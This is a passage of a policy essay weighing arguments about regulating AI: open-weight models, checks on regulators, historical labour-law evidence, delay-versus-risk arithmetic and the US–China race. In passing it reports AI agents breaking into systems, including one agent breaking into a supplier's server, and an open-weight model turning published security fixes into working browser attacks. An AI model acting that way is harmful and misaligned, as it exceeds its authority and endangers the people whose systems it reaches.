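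Less burdensome measures could help earlier. Authorities can block mergers before a monopoly forms. According to Shortform, Gurley suggested on the podcast that shared, open-source connectors between AI models and other software would let customers switch models easily. Easy switching would give customers some protection against high prices and objectionable answers, even in a market with few sellers.

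### Models that people run themselves

Open-weight models are the most distinctive part of Sacks's remedy. A hospital that runs one on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to an AI developer, and no developer can cut off its access. Palihapitiya imagined a Canadian hospital losing access to an American model because the developer disapproved of euthanasia, which is legal in Canada. Calacanis called the broader benefit "intelligence sovereignty", meaning that people can use AI to help them think without an outside company shaping the analysis.

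Users can also remove a developer's political restrictions. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to answer questions it had been trained to avoid because of Chinese censorship, and published the result. Only the developer could do that to a closed model. The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* reads the encyclical as favouring open intellectual property for much the same reason, so Leo and Sacks may agree more on this point than either has said.

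However, few individuals can run the best of these models at home. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot puts that model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Even at half a byte each, the parameters would take up about 1,500 gigabytes, more than twenty times the memory of a 64-gigabyte laptop. Most people will use Kimi through a hosting company, which can see what they type, or settle for a much smaller model. Large organisations get the full privacy benefit because they can run the model themselves.

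The effect on competition reaches more people, because any company with enough chips can host the model. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July because it lacked computing capacity. Krywko (2026) observed in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own machines. Willison (2026) found in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charged half as much as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5.

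How well these models can check the leading laboratories depends on how far behind they are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a common index and looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private.

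Other measurements give a somewhat longer gap. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. By any of these measures, a user who switches from a closed model to an open one gives up months of progress, a modest loss for most work.

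Closed models' lead over open ones may also grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread in repetitive automated work while closed laboratories pull ahead where they can learn from their users' feedback, and that the long-run outcome will depend more on money than on ability. Training is expensive, and companies that give away their weights can stop at any time, so Sacks's remedy depends on their choosing to continue.

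The case against open release is that mistakes are permanent, because nobody can recall the copies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test of GLM 5.3, another open-weight model. Software developers often publish a security fix before users receive the update, and the fix reveals the flaw. GLM turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same model to test their own systems, but they still have to get the fix onto every user's computer before an attacker strikes.

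Developers can take precautions before release. Maier reports that Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it, though someone with skill and computing power might train the ability back in. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found a more durable method in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered material useful for biological weapons out of a model's training data from the start, and the model then resisted extensive retraining on such material. This makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it, because the model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the question.

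Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, objects for a different reason. He wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called a "dystopian hellscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so its profits would suffer in such a world.

Because of this lag, Ergo's score already matches that of Claude Fable 5, the model the Commerce Department forced off the market in June. The index measures general ability, not skill at hacking, but anyone can now download a model about as capable as one that officials had treated as a security risk less than six months earlier. Controls on closed models alone therefore give defenders a few months. Those months could be valuable if officials used them to find out what a closed model can do, warn the owners of vulnerable systems, and ask for a delay in releasing the weights of an equally capable model only where the evidence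 showed a specific danger. A general ban on open weights would block every release to stop the much smaller number that are dangerous, and would give up the privacy and competition that open weights bring.

### Limits on a regulator

James Madison wrote in *Federalist* No. 51 that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged "to control itself". Sacks borrows the second requirement. Legislators who wanted an AI regulator could try several ways to meet his objection, though none is certain to work.

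Lawmakers could start with a narrow statute that lists the dangers the agency may consider, such as biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over a model, and forbids it to consider the political or moral views in a model's answers. Officials would have to go back to Congress to add anything else to the list, such as microaggressions. The FCC's record shows that a ban on censorship does not stop an official from making threats, so the statute should also let companies sue over informal pressure and should require the agency to publish its requests to them.

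Courts have become better able to enforce such limits. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024, American judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. In the same year the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone else's speech. But judges can act only if somebody sues, and a developer that expects to need the agency's goodwill may decide not to.

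A well-drafted AI statute could subject orders like the one against Anthropic to more review by judges. That order relied on export controls, which Congress has exempted from most of the ordinary law on reviewing agencies' decisions. The statute could let officials stop a release in an emergency but make the order lapse after 14 days unless a judge renewed it. Fourteen days is the usual limit when a federal court issues a restraining order without hearing the other side. The Commerce Department kept some of its controls on Anthropic for 18 days, so under such a rule it would have had to show a judge its evidence about the jailbreak, including evidence on whether other models could do the same thing.

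A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The results have been mixed. Congress stopped the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, when the Patriot Act provision behind it was about to expire, and let the provision lapse in 2020. But in 2012, 2018 and 2024 it renewed another surveillance power, which covers foreigners' communications and also picks up some from Americans. An expiry date gives critics a regular chance to argue for changes and would remove tests that had become useless. But a developer could wait for a law to expire, hoping that a divided Congress would fail to renew it.

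Legislators could also leave most of the inspecting to private regulators. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark of Anthropic and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would choose among them, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. No single office would then decide what every model may say. But developers would look for the most lenient regulator, and the government would need enough expertise to notice when a regulator was too lenient.

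An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how to reduce that problem. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors became much less likely to pass factories that broke the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The White House Accord lets each AI company hire its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

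## The argument from rising living standards since 1891

Bill Gurley used history to argue against Pope Leo XIV, who chose his name partly in honour of Leo XIII. On All-In, Gurley described *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical of 1891, as a warning that the Industrial Revolution would be bad for people. He said people now work fewer hours than they did then, earn several times as much, live longer and rarely die on the job. He credited "technology, innovation and capitalism", and said Leo XIII had got it "precisely wrong".

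Even if the improvements are real, Gurley's argument holds only if technology and markets produced them without much help from labour laws, and if Leo XIII opposed technology and markets.

### Gurley's figures

Gurley gave no sources, but historical data exist for each of his claims.

| Measure | Gurley's figure | Historical data |
|---|---|---|
| Working week | From over 60 hours to 34 | From about 60 hours to about 42 for full-time American workers |
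| Real wages | Up 8 to 10 times | Up about 6 times per hour in the United States, or 8 times with benefits |
| Median worker's pay | More than a doctor earned in 1891 | Probably true in the United States |
| World income per person | From $1,500 to $20,000 | From about $2,000 to about $17,000 |
| American child labour | From 18% to zero | From 18% of children aged 10 to 15 to a small remainder |
| Deaths at work | Down 40 times | Down about 18 times in the United States since 1913 |
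| Life expectancy | Up 60% | Up about 75% in the United States, and more than doubled worldwide |
| Extreme poverty | From 75% of humanity to under 10% | From about 72% to about 10% |

The 34-hour week is the American average for all private-sector jobs, including part-time ones, which were much rarer in 1891. The International Labour Organization put the worldwide average just before the pandemic at about 44 hours.

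American factory workers earned roughly 15 cents an hour around 1890. Consumer prices have risen about 36-fold since then, so that wage equals about $5.40 today. The average American worker below management level now earns a little over $30 an hour, and employers also pay for health insurance and pensions, which almost no factory worker had in 1891. Estimates of a typical American doctor's income around 1900 range from $750 to $1,500 a year, or roughly $30,000 to $60,000 in today's money. The median full-time worker now earns slightly more than the top of that range. The world income figures are in 2011 dollars and come from the Maddison Project, a database that economic historians maintain.

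Nobody counted American deaths at work in 1891, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics documented about 23,000 in 1913, or 61 for every 100,000 workers. By 2024 the rate had fallen to 3.3, partly because people left mines and farms for offices. Child labour has not ended either. American inspectors still find several thousand children a year in illegal jobs, and UNICEF and the International Labour Organization counted 138 million child labourers worldwide in 2024.

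Gurley's poverty figure is close to the estimate for 1890 by the economists François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson. It is also his best evidence for markets, because much of the fall in poverty since 1980 came in China and India after their governments loosened control of the economy. He exaggerated a few numbers and understated one, but he was right about the direction of all of them.

### What Leo XIII asked of the state

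Gurley is less accurate about the encyclical. In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII objected to the terms on which employers hired people, but he did not ask any government to slow the spread of machinery. He wanted the law to step in when a class of people suffered harm that nothing else could prevent. Even then, he held that the law "must not undertake more, nor proceed further" than the remedy required.

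Leo wanted working hours to stay within a person's strength, with shorter hours for miners, and Sundays free for rest and worship. He thought employers should keep children out of factories until their bodies and minds had developed enough, and that women were naturally suited to work at home. He believed wages had to be enough to support a "frugal and well-behaved wage-earner", and that a man who accepted less because he had no alternative was a victim of force, even if he had signed a contract.

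Leo XIII, however, preferred to let workers' associations or joint boards settle the details of wages, hours and factory safety, with the state as a last resort. He condemned socialism and wanted governments to protect private property, help more workers become owners and avoid excessive taxes.

So Leo XIII had asked for several of the improvements on Gurley's list. Shorter hours and the end of child labour in factories are evidence against Leo only if they would have come just as soon without the kind of laws he supported. Gurley's argument is stronger on growth. Leo wrote that it is "only by the labor of working men that States grow rich", which leaves out machines and scientific knowledge, and he did not suggest that ordinary workers would one day earn several times what they earned then.

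### The encyclical's influence on labour law

*Two popes, two industrial revolutions* (Lichtenberg and Schneider, 2026) calls *Rerum Novarum* a spiritual foundation of European social democracy and of Roosevelt's New Deal, and traces the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain directly to it. *The Myth of Rerum Novarum* (2012) is sceptical of such accounts and argues that the encyclical's drafters thought of workers' associations mainly as religious brotherhoods. An early draft called for a wage that could support a family, but a cardinal replaced this with a lower standard. Britain had trade unions long before the encyclical appeared in 1891, and governments had also begun to act. In 1890 the German emperor held a conference on labour protection in Berlin and invited the pope.

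The encyclical influenced law most clearly through American priests. Leo XIII had stated a moral right to a living wage, and *Just Wages*, in *First Things*, explains that it was his American commentators who inferred that the state should enforce it. The most important was John A. Ryan, a priest and economist who published *A Living Wage* in 1906. According to *Strange Bedfellows* (Hammond, 2010), Ryan based his case on papal encyclicals and helped to draft Minnesota's minimum wage law.

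In Oregon another priest, Edwin O'Hara, chaired the committee whose work led to a minimum wage law for women in 1913, according to Oregon Encyclopedia's *Fr. Edwin O'Hara*. He then chaired the commission that enforced it. Oregon Encyclopedia's *Oregon Industrial Welfare Commission* calls the law the first compulsory one in the country. The commission could examine payrolls and set wages and hours for women and minors, and employers who disobeyed faced fines of up to $100 and three months in jail.

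But O'Hara and Ryan did not invent the minimum wage. Prasch (2010) writes in *Monsignor John Ryan on the ethics and economics of minimum wage legislation* that American legislators copied laws from Australia, New Zealand and England. In Australia, Justice Henry Higgins ruled in 1907 that a fair wage must keep a labourer and his family in "frugal comfort", which closely resembles Leo XIII's language. Bob Hawke, a former prime minister, said that the encyclical had deeply influenced Higgins. Higgins, however, was the son of a Protestant clergyman. A Jesuit who lectured on the case at Australian Catholic University (2017) thought the two men's views were similar but wanted more evidence before attributing the ruling to the encyclical.

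*What Rerum Novarum Did and Did Not Do* (Drake, 2025) shows that American union leaders quoted the encyclical in support of fair wages, while business leaders quoted its attack on socialism to discredit workers' broader demands. The encyclical gave reformers an argument and some capable allies, but the main labour laws would probably have been passed without it.

### How much came from growth

Most of the rise in incomes cannot have come from labour law. In 1891 the world produced about $2,000 per person a year. Even if governments had divided all of it equally, today's average would be more than eight times what each person received. ITIF's *The Pope’s AI Encyclical Marks the Triumph of Social Capitalism Over Neoliberalism* (2026) makes the same point against Leo XIV, saying that without productivity growth "we would all be paupers and peasants". But Leo XIV criticised a mindset focused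 "solely" on finance or productivity, and someone who welcomes growth can share that criticism.

Growth does not always reach workers quickly. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the following sixty years wages grew faster than output. When Leo XIII wrote in 1891, British workers had been gaining for half a century, which supports Gurley's argument, but wages had lagged behind output for two generations before that.

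### What labour laws achieved

Economists have studied child labour laws most closely, and they disagree. In *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2024), a free-market economist quotes the historians Carolyn Tuttle and Simone Wegge, who argue that British child labour peaked in the 1830s, before the first enforceable law in 1847. He adds that rising prosperity usually makes a practice unwelcome before legislators ban it. The 1847 date is disputable because an 1833 act had already banned children under nine from most textile mills and appointed inspectors.

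Using the US censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910, Carolyn Moehling found that minimum working ages had contributed little to the decline in child labour. She compared children just below a state's minimum age with slightly older ones, before and after the law, in states with and without one. Suppose a state bars children under 14 from factories, and the share of 13-year-olds at work then falls by 6 percentage points, while the share of 14-year-olds, whom the law does not cover, falls by 4. The difference is 2 points. If the same difference is 1 point in states with no such law, the law accounts for 1 point of the 6, and other causes for the rest.

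She had only samples of the census. Russo and Feigenbaum (2020), in *Regulating Child Labor*, used the complete records from 1880 to 1930 and found large effects from both child labour laws and compulsory schooling. The effects were greatest in big cities and among the children of immigrants. They were mixed among Black children and white children in the countryside, whom the reformers had not been trying to reach. Clay, Lingwall and Stephens (2012), in *Do Schooling Laws Matter?*, found that the attendance laws of this period put more children in school, although earlier researchers had seen little effect. Bugni (2012), in *Child labor legislation*, warns that comparisons between states can mislead, so the newer estimates are not conclusive either.

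The timing fits both accounts. Robert Whaples counts 24 states with a minimum age for factory work by 1900 and 17 more by 1910. The census recorded about 18 per cent of children at work until 1910 and 8.5 per cent in 1920, but census-takers did the 1920 count in January, when farms had little work for children.

The evidence on working hours favours Gurley until the 1930s. Claudia Goldin found that state limits on women's hours had very little effect by 1920, and that men's hours fell just as much. The national law of 1938 had a larger effect. It required employers in wholesale trade to pay extra for long weeks but exempted most shops. Dora Costa compared the two and found that the law cut the share of employees working more than 40 hours by at least 18 per cent.

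Workers' compensation had different effects in different industries. Before states introduced it, mostly in the 1910s, an injured worker usually had to prove that the employer had been negligent. Under the new laws, employers paid regardless of fault. James Chelius found that deaths from machinery then fell, but Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose. Factory owners could put guards on machines, but mine owners could not watch each man working alone underground, and a miner who expected compensation had slightly less reason to stop and prop up the roof. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi later estimated that without workers' compensation, American deaths on the job would be between a fifth and a third higher.

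The best-designed study looked at workplace inspections in California, where the state's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have picked but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more. They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close. A cut of 9.4 per cent is small next to an 18-fold fall in deaths, but it measures the effect of one more inspection in a state that already had safety laws. Having no safety laws at all could make a much larger difference.

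Some of the gains came from law and technology together. Engineers invented water filters, and city governments paid for most of them. David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated that filtering and chlorinating water accounted for nearly half of the fall in death rates in large American cities between 1900 and 1936. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees later corrected errors in the data and found a much smaller effect.

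Gurley is right that growth caused most of the rise in living standards, but wrong to give law no credit. Laws spread some of the gains sooner, often to people with little bargaining power, such as the children of immigrants. The United States also became the richest large country during the decades when its states were passing these laws. That does not prove the laws helped, but they plainly did not stop progress. They limited how employers could use machinery and workers, but did not require anyone to get a permit to invent a machine. The history therefore supports inspection and liability for AI more than licensing or a pause.

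### Andreessen's claim that delay costs lives

Marc Andreessen makes a stronger claim than Gurley. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He said AI could reduce deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, among other causes.

Nuclear power, which he thinks excessive caution has held back, is a good precedent for his argument. Germany began closing its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and replaced most of their output with power from fossil fuels. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, and few of their families would have known the cause.

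"Murder" is the wrong word, since it would also apply to an investor who funded a photo app when he could have funded a vaccine. But Andreessen is right that a regulator who delays a useful technology is responsible for some deaths, and anyone who proposes a delay should say how many.

### When a delay would be worth it

Let *D* be the number of lives lost by waiting, *N* the number of lives a catastrophe would take, and *Δp* the amount by which the delay cuts the probability of that catastrophe. If only expected deaths matter, a delay is justified when

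*Δp × N > D*

Suppose a year's delay causes one million deaths, and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. To break even, the delay must cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.0125 percentage points. Lowering the risk from 1 per cent to 0.98 per cent would therefore justify the delay, but lowering it to 0.99 per cent would not.

| Lives lost by a year's delay | Break-even cut if a catastrophe kills 8 billion | Break-even cut if it kills 80 million |
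|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.00125 percentage points | 0.125 percentage points |
| 1 million | 0.0125 | 1.25 |
| 10 million | 0.125 | 12.5 |
| 62 million | 0.775 | 77.5 |

The last row covers the case in which a year's delay would lead to about 62 million deaths, as many as now occur each year from all causes. Even then, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.8 percentage points. For a disaster that killed 1 per cent of humanity, the same delay would almost never be worth it.

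### The unknown inputs

Nobody knows *D*. A year's delay loses as many lives as AI would save per year once people use it fully, which is more than it would save in its first year. Suppose AI would save 100,000 lives in its first year, 500,000 in its second and a million in every year after that. Starting a year later would lose 100,000 lives in the first year, 400,000 in the second and 500,000 in the third, which adds up to a million.

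The calculation assumes that hospitals and drug companies would also be exactly a year late, which they might not be. Doctors could spend the year learning to use the models they already have, and a new drug would still need years of trials on patients. If organisations limit the pace of progress more than models do, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue, a short pause in training would cause far fewer deaths than calculated. And if Larkspur alone held back its model for a month, most patients could benefit from a competitor's.

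*Δp* is even harder to estimate. It is the part of the risk that the delay removes, so even a very high risk does not justify a delay in which nobody learns anything. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. At that level of risk, a year's delay would break even if it removed one four-hundredth of the risk, but if the true risk is 1 in 10,000, removing all of it would not be enough. The survey answers were guesses, and nobody can tell from the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 which figure is closer.

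A delay could even make *Δp* negative, if the careful developers stopped and careless ones caught up.

People should be suspicious of the small break-even figure, even though it looks like a strong argument for delay, because nobody can measure a change of 0.0125 percentage points. A campaigner could use the same calculation to block almost any invention by imagining a way for it to end the world and asserting a change of that size. A regulator who used it would need to identify something definite that the delay would make possible, such as the completion of a bioweapons test, and would have to show again that a second year justified the loss of another million lives.

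Shorter delays need less justification. If deaths from delay are spread evenly over the year, the 30-day review in Trump's June executive order would lead to about 82,000 deaths, and it would have to cut risk by about 0.001 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. California's SB 53 imposes no waiting period, so Andreessen's argument barely applies to it.

### What the calculation omits

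The sum treats every death as equal. Many of the people better medicine would save are old and might gain ten years each, while extinction would also kill children with seventy years ahead of them. Counting years of life would strengthen the case for delay, and counting the people who would never be born would strengthen it further. But AI might help prevent a pandemic or another disaster, and delay would prolong that danger. The sum also leaves out gains that save no lives, such as higher incomes in poor countries.

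Adding up the lives at stake does not show who would be harmed. A delay would harm people with incurable diseases, perhaps fatally, and a disaster would harm people who never use AI. Nobody would have asked either group. Leo XIV would probably object to adding up lives in this way at all, but a legislature that refuses to do so still has to decide how long developers should wait.

The two mistakes also differ in whether anyone can correct them, because an extinction would leave nobody to change the policy. A government that finds it has been too cautious can shorten the delay, as Congress did for new drugs in 1992, though this does not bring back the people who died in the meantime.

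### Whether past technologies are a guide

Gurley and Andreessen both rely on the record of earlier technologies, which is good. Vaccines, electricity and artificial fertiliser all met opposition, and all saved or improved enormous numbers of lives. No prediction that a machine would ruin humanity has come true so far.

But people can look back only on technologies that their ancestors survived, so a perfect record of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The record also includes technologies that did great harm until governments acted. Oil companies sold leaded petrol for decades after doctors first warned that it was poisonous, and it damaged children's brains around the world. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

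Societies have usually made new technologies safe by writing rules after accidents happened. Boilers on American steamboats exploded so often in the early nineteenth century that Congress passed a safety law in 1838. When that proved too weak, it passed a stricter one in 1852 with federal inspectors. Most explosions killed far fewer than a hundred people, though the worst killed more, and people could learn from them. That method should work again for most uses of AI, such as reading scans or ranking loan applications, and Gurley's optimism about them is reasonable. It would not work for a model that helped someone release a deadly pathogen, because the first accident could kill millions. The closest precedent for such destructive power is the nuclear weapon, and no government has let private companies decide who gets one.

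## The argument that regulation would let China win

Peter Thiel objects that Pope Leo XIV's call for regulation would slow only the United States. At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June 2026, he said that Leo was in effect "working for the Chinese Communists", a phrase CNN used in the headline of its report by Walters. The audience laughed, according to the National Catholic Reporter. No recording exists to confirm his exact words, but reporters took notes at the panel, which he shared with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, according to the CNN passages quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *JD Vance’s puppet master having a very normal one* (2026).

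Thiel repeated the argument on the record, in a podcast released on 24 September. He told Mathias Döpfner, who runs the German publisher Axel Springer, that "the Communist Party of China is not going to listen to the pope". Americans might listen, he said, so the encyclical was in effect "working for the Communist party". Constantin (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China*, also quotes him as saying that Leo was not a communist agent but was "at least acting as a useful idiot". Hale (2026), in *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists*, notes that Thiel admitted this was perhaps "too harsh".

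Several Catholic scholars replied to the insult. The church historian Massimo Faggioli told the National Catholic Reporter that it showed a wartime mentality in which anyone who is not an ally is assumed to work for the enemy. But Thiel's claim about the encyclical's effects could be true however rudely he put it. It has four premises: regulation would slow American developers significantly, China would not slow down too, the American lead is small enough to lose, and losing it would be worse than the risks of racing.

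### Whether China would slow down too

Thiel is surely right that the Chinese Communist Party will not take instructions from a pope. But it may have its own reasons for caution, and it already requires companies to get a regulator's approval before they release a chatbot to the public. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for global governance of AI. Faggioli (2026), in *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, notes that influential Catholic observers disagree about whether China is sincere. A country that is behind gains from a general slowdown, so Xi's speech is weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

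The two countries may also have different goals. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use and were not aiming for "artificial general intelligence", roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. If so, slower progress at the frontier would hurt China less than the United States, and China might agree to it more readily. But Chinese companies are building frontier models as fast as they can.

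Trump and Xi have discussed AI twice. After their September summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. They met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no written statement from the talks that says so. Neither government has promised to delay a model. For now, American legislators have to assume that China would not slow down just because the United States did.

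### How large the American lead is

By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public American models in early December. The gap depends on when models are released. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at the same stage, and K3.1 Pro was 64. Moonshot had sold access to K3.1 Pro for twelve days before releasing its weights, so the gap for paying customers was 52 days. Willison notes that on its first day the model scored 55 on a widely used index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

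Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It also finds that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open software, and a trend fitted to a few models can easily change.

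The gap was wider in hacking, at least in the summer. American and British government testers examined Kimi K3 in July, partly on its ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, Shen reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). But Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap between open and closed models in cyberattacks is still roughly four to seven months, as AISI estimated in July. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

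China is much further behind in hardware. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them this year, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Its best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so its total output of computing power is about 25 times smaller. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, in large part because American export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Epoch AI, which also published Somala and Bye's analysis, calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-speed memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

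Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated how many chips that power would run. Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The range is 36,000 to 141,000, so the true share could be between 3 and 12 per cent.

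Chinese developers can use more computing power than these figures show, because they also rent computers abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented capacity at a million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By comparison, Huawei's 1.5 million chips would equal roughly 750,000 H100s if each matched the company's newest model. China also has plenty of buildings and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds there, compared with 56 in the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) says China's power supply could help narrow the gap. For that to happen, China would have to get the chips to use the power.

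Chinese developers have come within months of the frontier with far fewer chips, probably because reproducing a result takes less computing power than finding it first. They can read American research and train on the answers of American models. The United States could therefore lose its lead in public models within a few months, but its lead in chips should last for years and would help its developers recover. None of these measurements supports David Gibson of Fordham University, who told the National Catholic Reporter that the Chinese were "actually running ahead" of the Americans.

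America's lead in chips also depends on regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Anyone who fears losing to China has good reason to want a binding rule against these sales, even though it would cost an American company a great deal of money.

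### Which rules cost speed

AI rules vary widely in how much time they take. The table compares those times with a 93-day lead, assuming China does not slow down.

| Rule | Delay | American lead left |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | None | 93 days |
| Publishing a safety framework and test results | None, if they are ready by release day | 93 days |
| Protecting a model's weights from theft | Little or none | 93 days, or more if it stops a theft |
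| A 30-day review before release | 30 days | 63 days |
| A 90-day review before release | 90 days | 3 days |
| A six-month pause in training | About 180 days | None, with China about three months ahead |

If Larkspur had to report that its agent had broken into a supplier's server, a few employees would spend some days on the report, and the company would still release its next model on schedule. California's SB 53 may have burdened Anthropic somewhat since January, but it clearly did not prevent the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

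Reviews before release slow developers down, though less than they seem to. A developer can train its next model while officials examine the last one, and its staff can keep using the finished model for research. If every model comes out 30 days late, the American lead shrinks by 30 days in total, not by another 30 days with each release. Chinese developers who train on American models' answers would also have to wait 30 days longer for those answers. None of this applies to a pause in training, which would stop work on the next model.

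So a pause or a long review would slow developers appreciably, as Thiel assumes regulation does, but the rules that American states have passed mostly do not. The longest interruption to any American developer so far was the 18 days of export controls on Anthropic, which officials imposed for national security reasons.

### When racing is the best choice

Game theory helps assess the remaining premise, that losing would be worse than racing. Suppose each country can either race or hold back, and each outcome has the invented score shown below. *W* is what a country gains by racing while the other holds back.

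| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US restrains itself** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China *W* |
| **The US races** | US *W*, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If *W* is 4, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whatever China does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if China restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if both restrained themselves. Assurances do not help, because a government that believed the other's promise would still gain by breaking its own.

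If *W* is 2, a country that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back, since 3 is more than 2, but it should still race if it expects the other to race. If China holds back with probability *p*, the United States gets an average of 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If *W* is 2.5, *p* has to be above two thirds. A credible assurance that the other country will hold back could therefore change what both countries do.

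Winning alone, *W*, is worth a lot to someone who mainly fears the other country's power. To someone who mainly fears that people will lose control of the models, it is worth less than a joint slowdown, because a country that hurries to win also endangers itself. Thiel's premise about losing is that 1 is greater than 0, so a country whose rival is racing should race too. That would be false if racing were dangerous enough to bring the 1 below zero. But a country that stops alone is still in danger, because the other country's model could still cause a disaster that crosses borders. Stopping alone is therefore unattractive even to people who are very worried about AI.

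It is hard to say how bad losing would be. If organisations take years to absorb new models, as Kapoor and his colleagues expect, being three months behind would do little harm. If models increasingly build their successors, a short lead could grow into a long one, making both losing and racing more dangerous. Real governments also choose repeatedly, unlike the players in the table. Even when *W* is 4, a government may keep its word if it knows that cheating would bring only a few weeks' advantage before the other side noticed and resumed racing.

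### What verification would have to supply

Inspectors would have to find the large data centres, identify the chips in them, and determine whether those chips are being used to train a bigger model or to answer customers' questions. They would have to do it quickly, since evidence that took six months to arrive would come too late if a rival were only three months behind.

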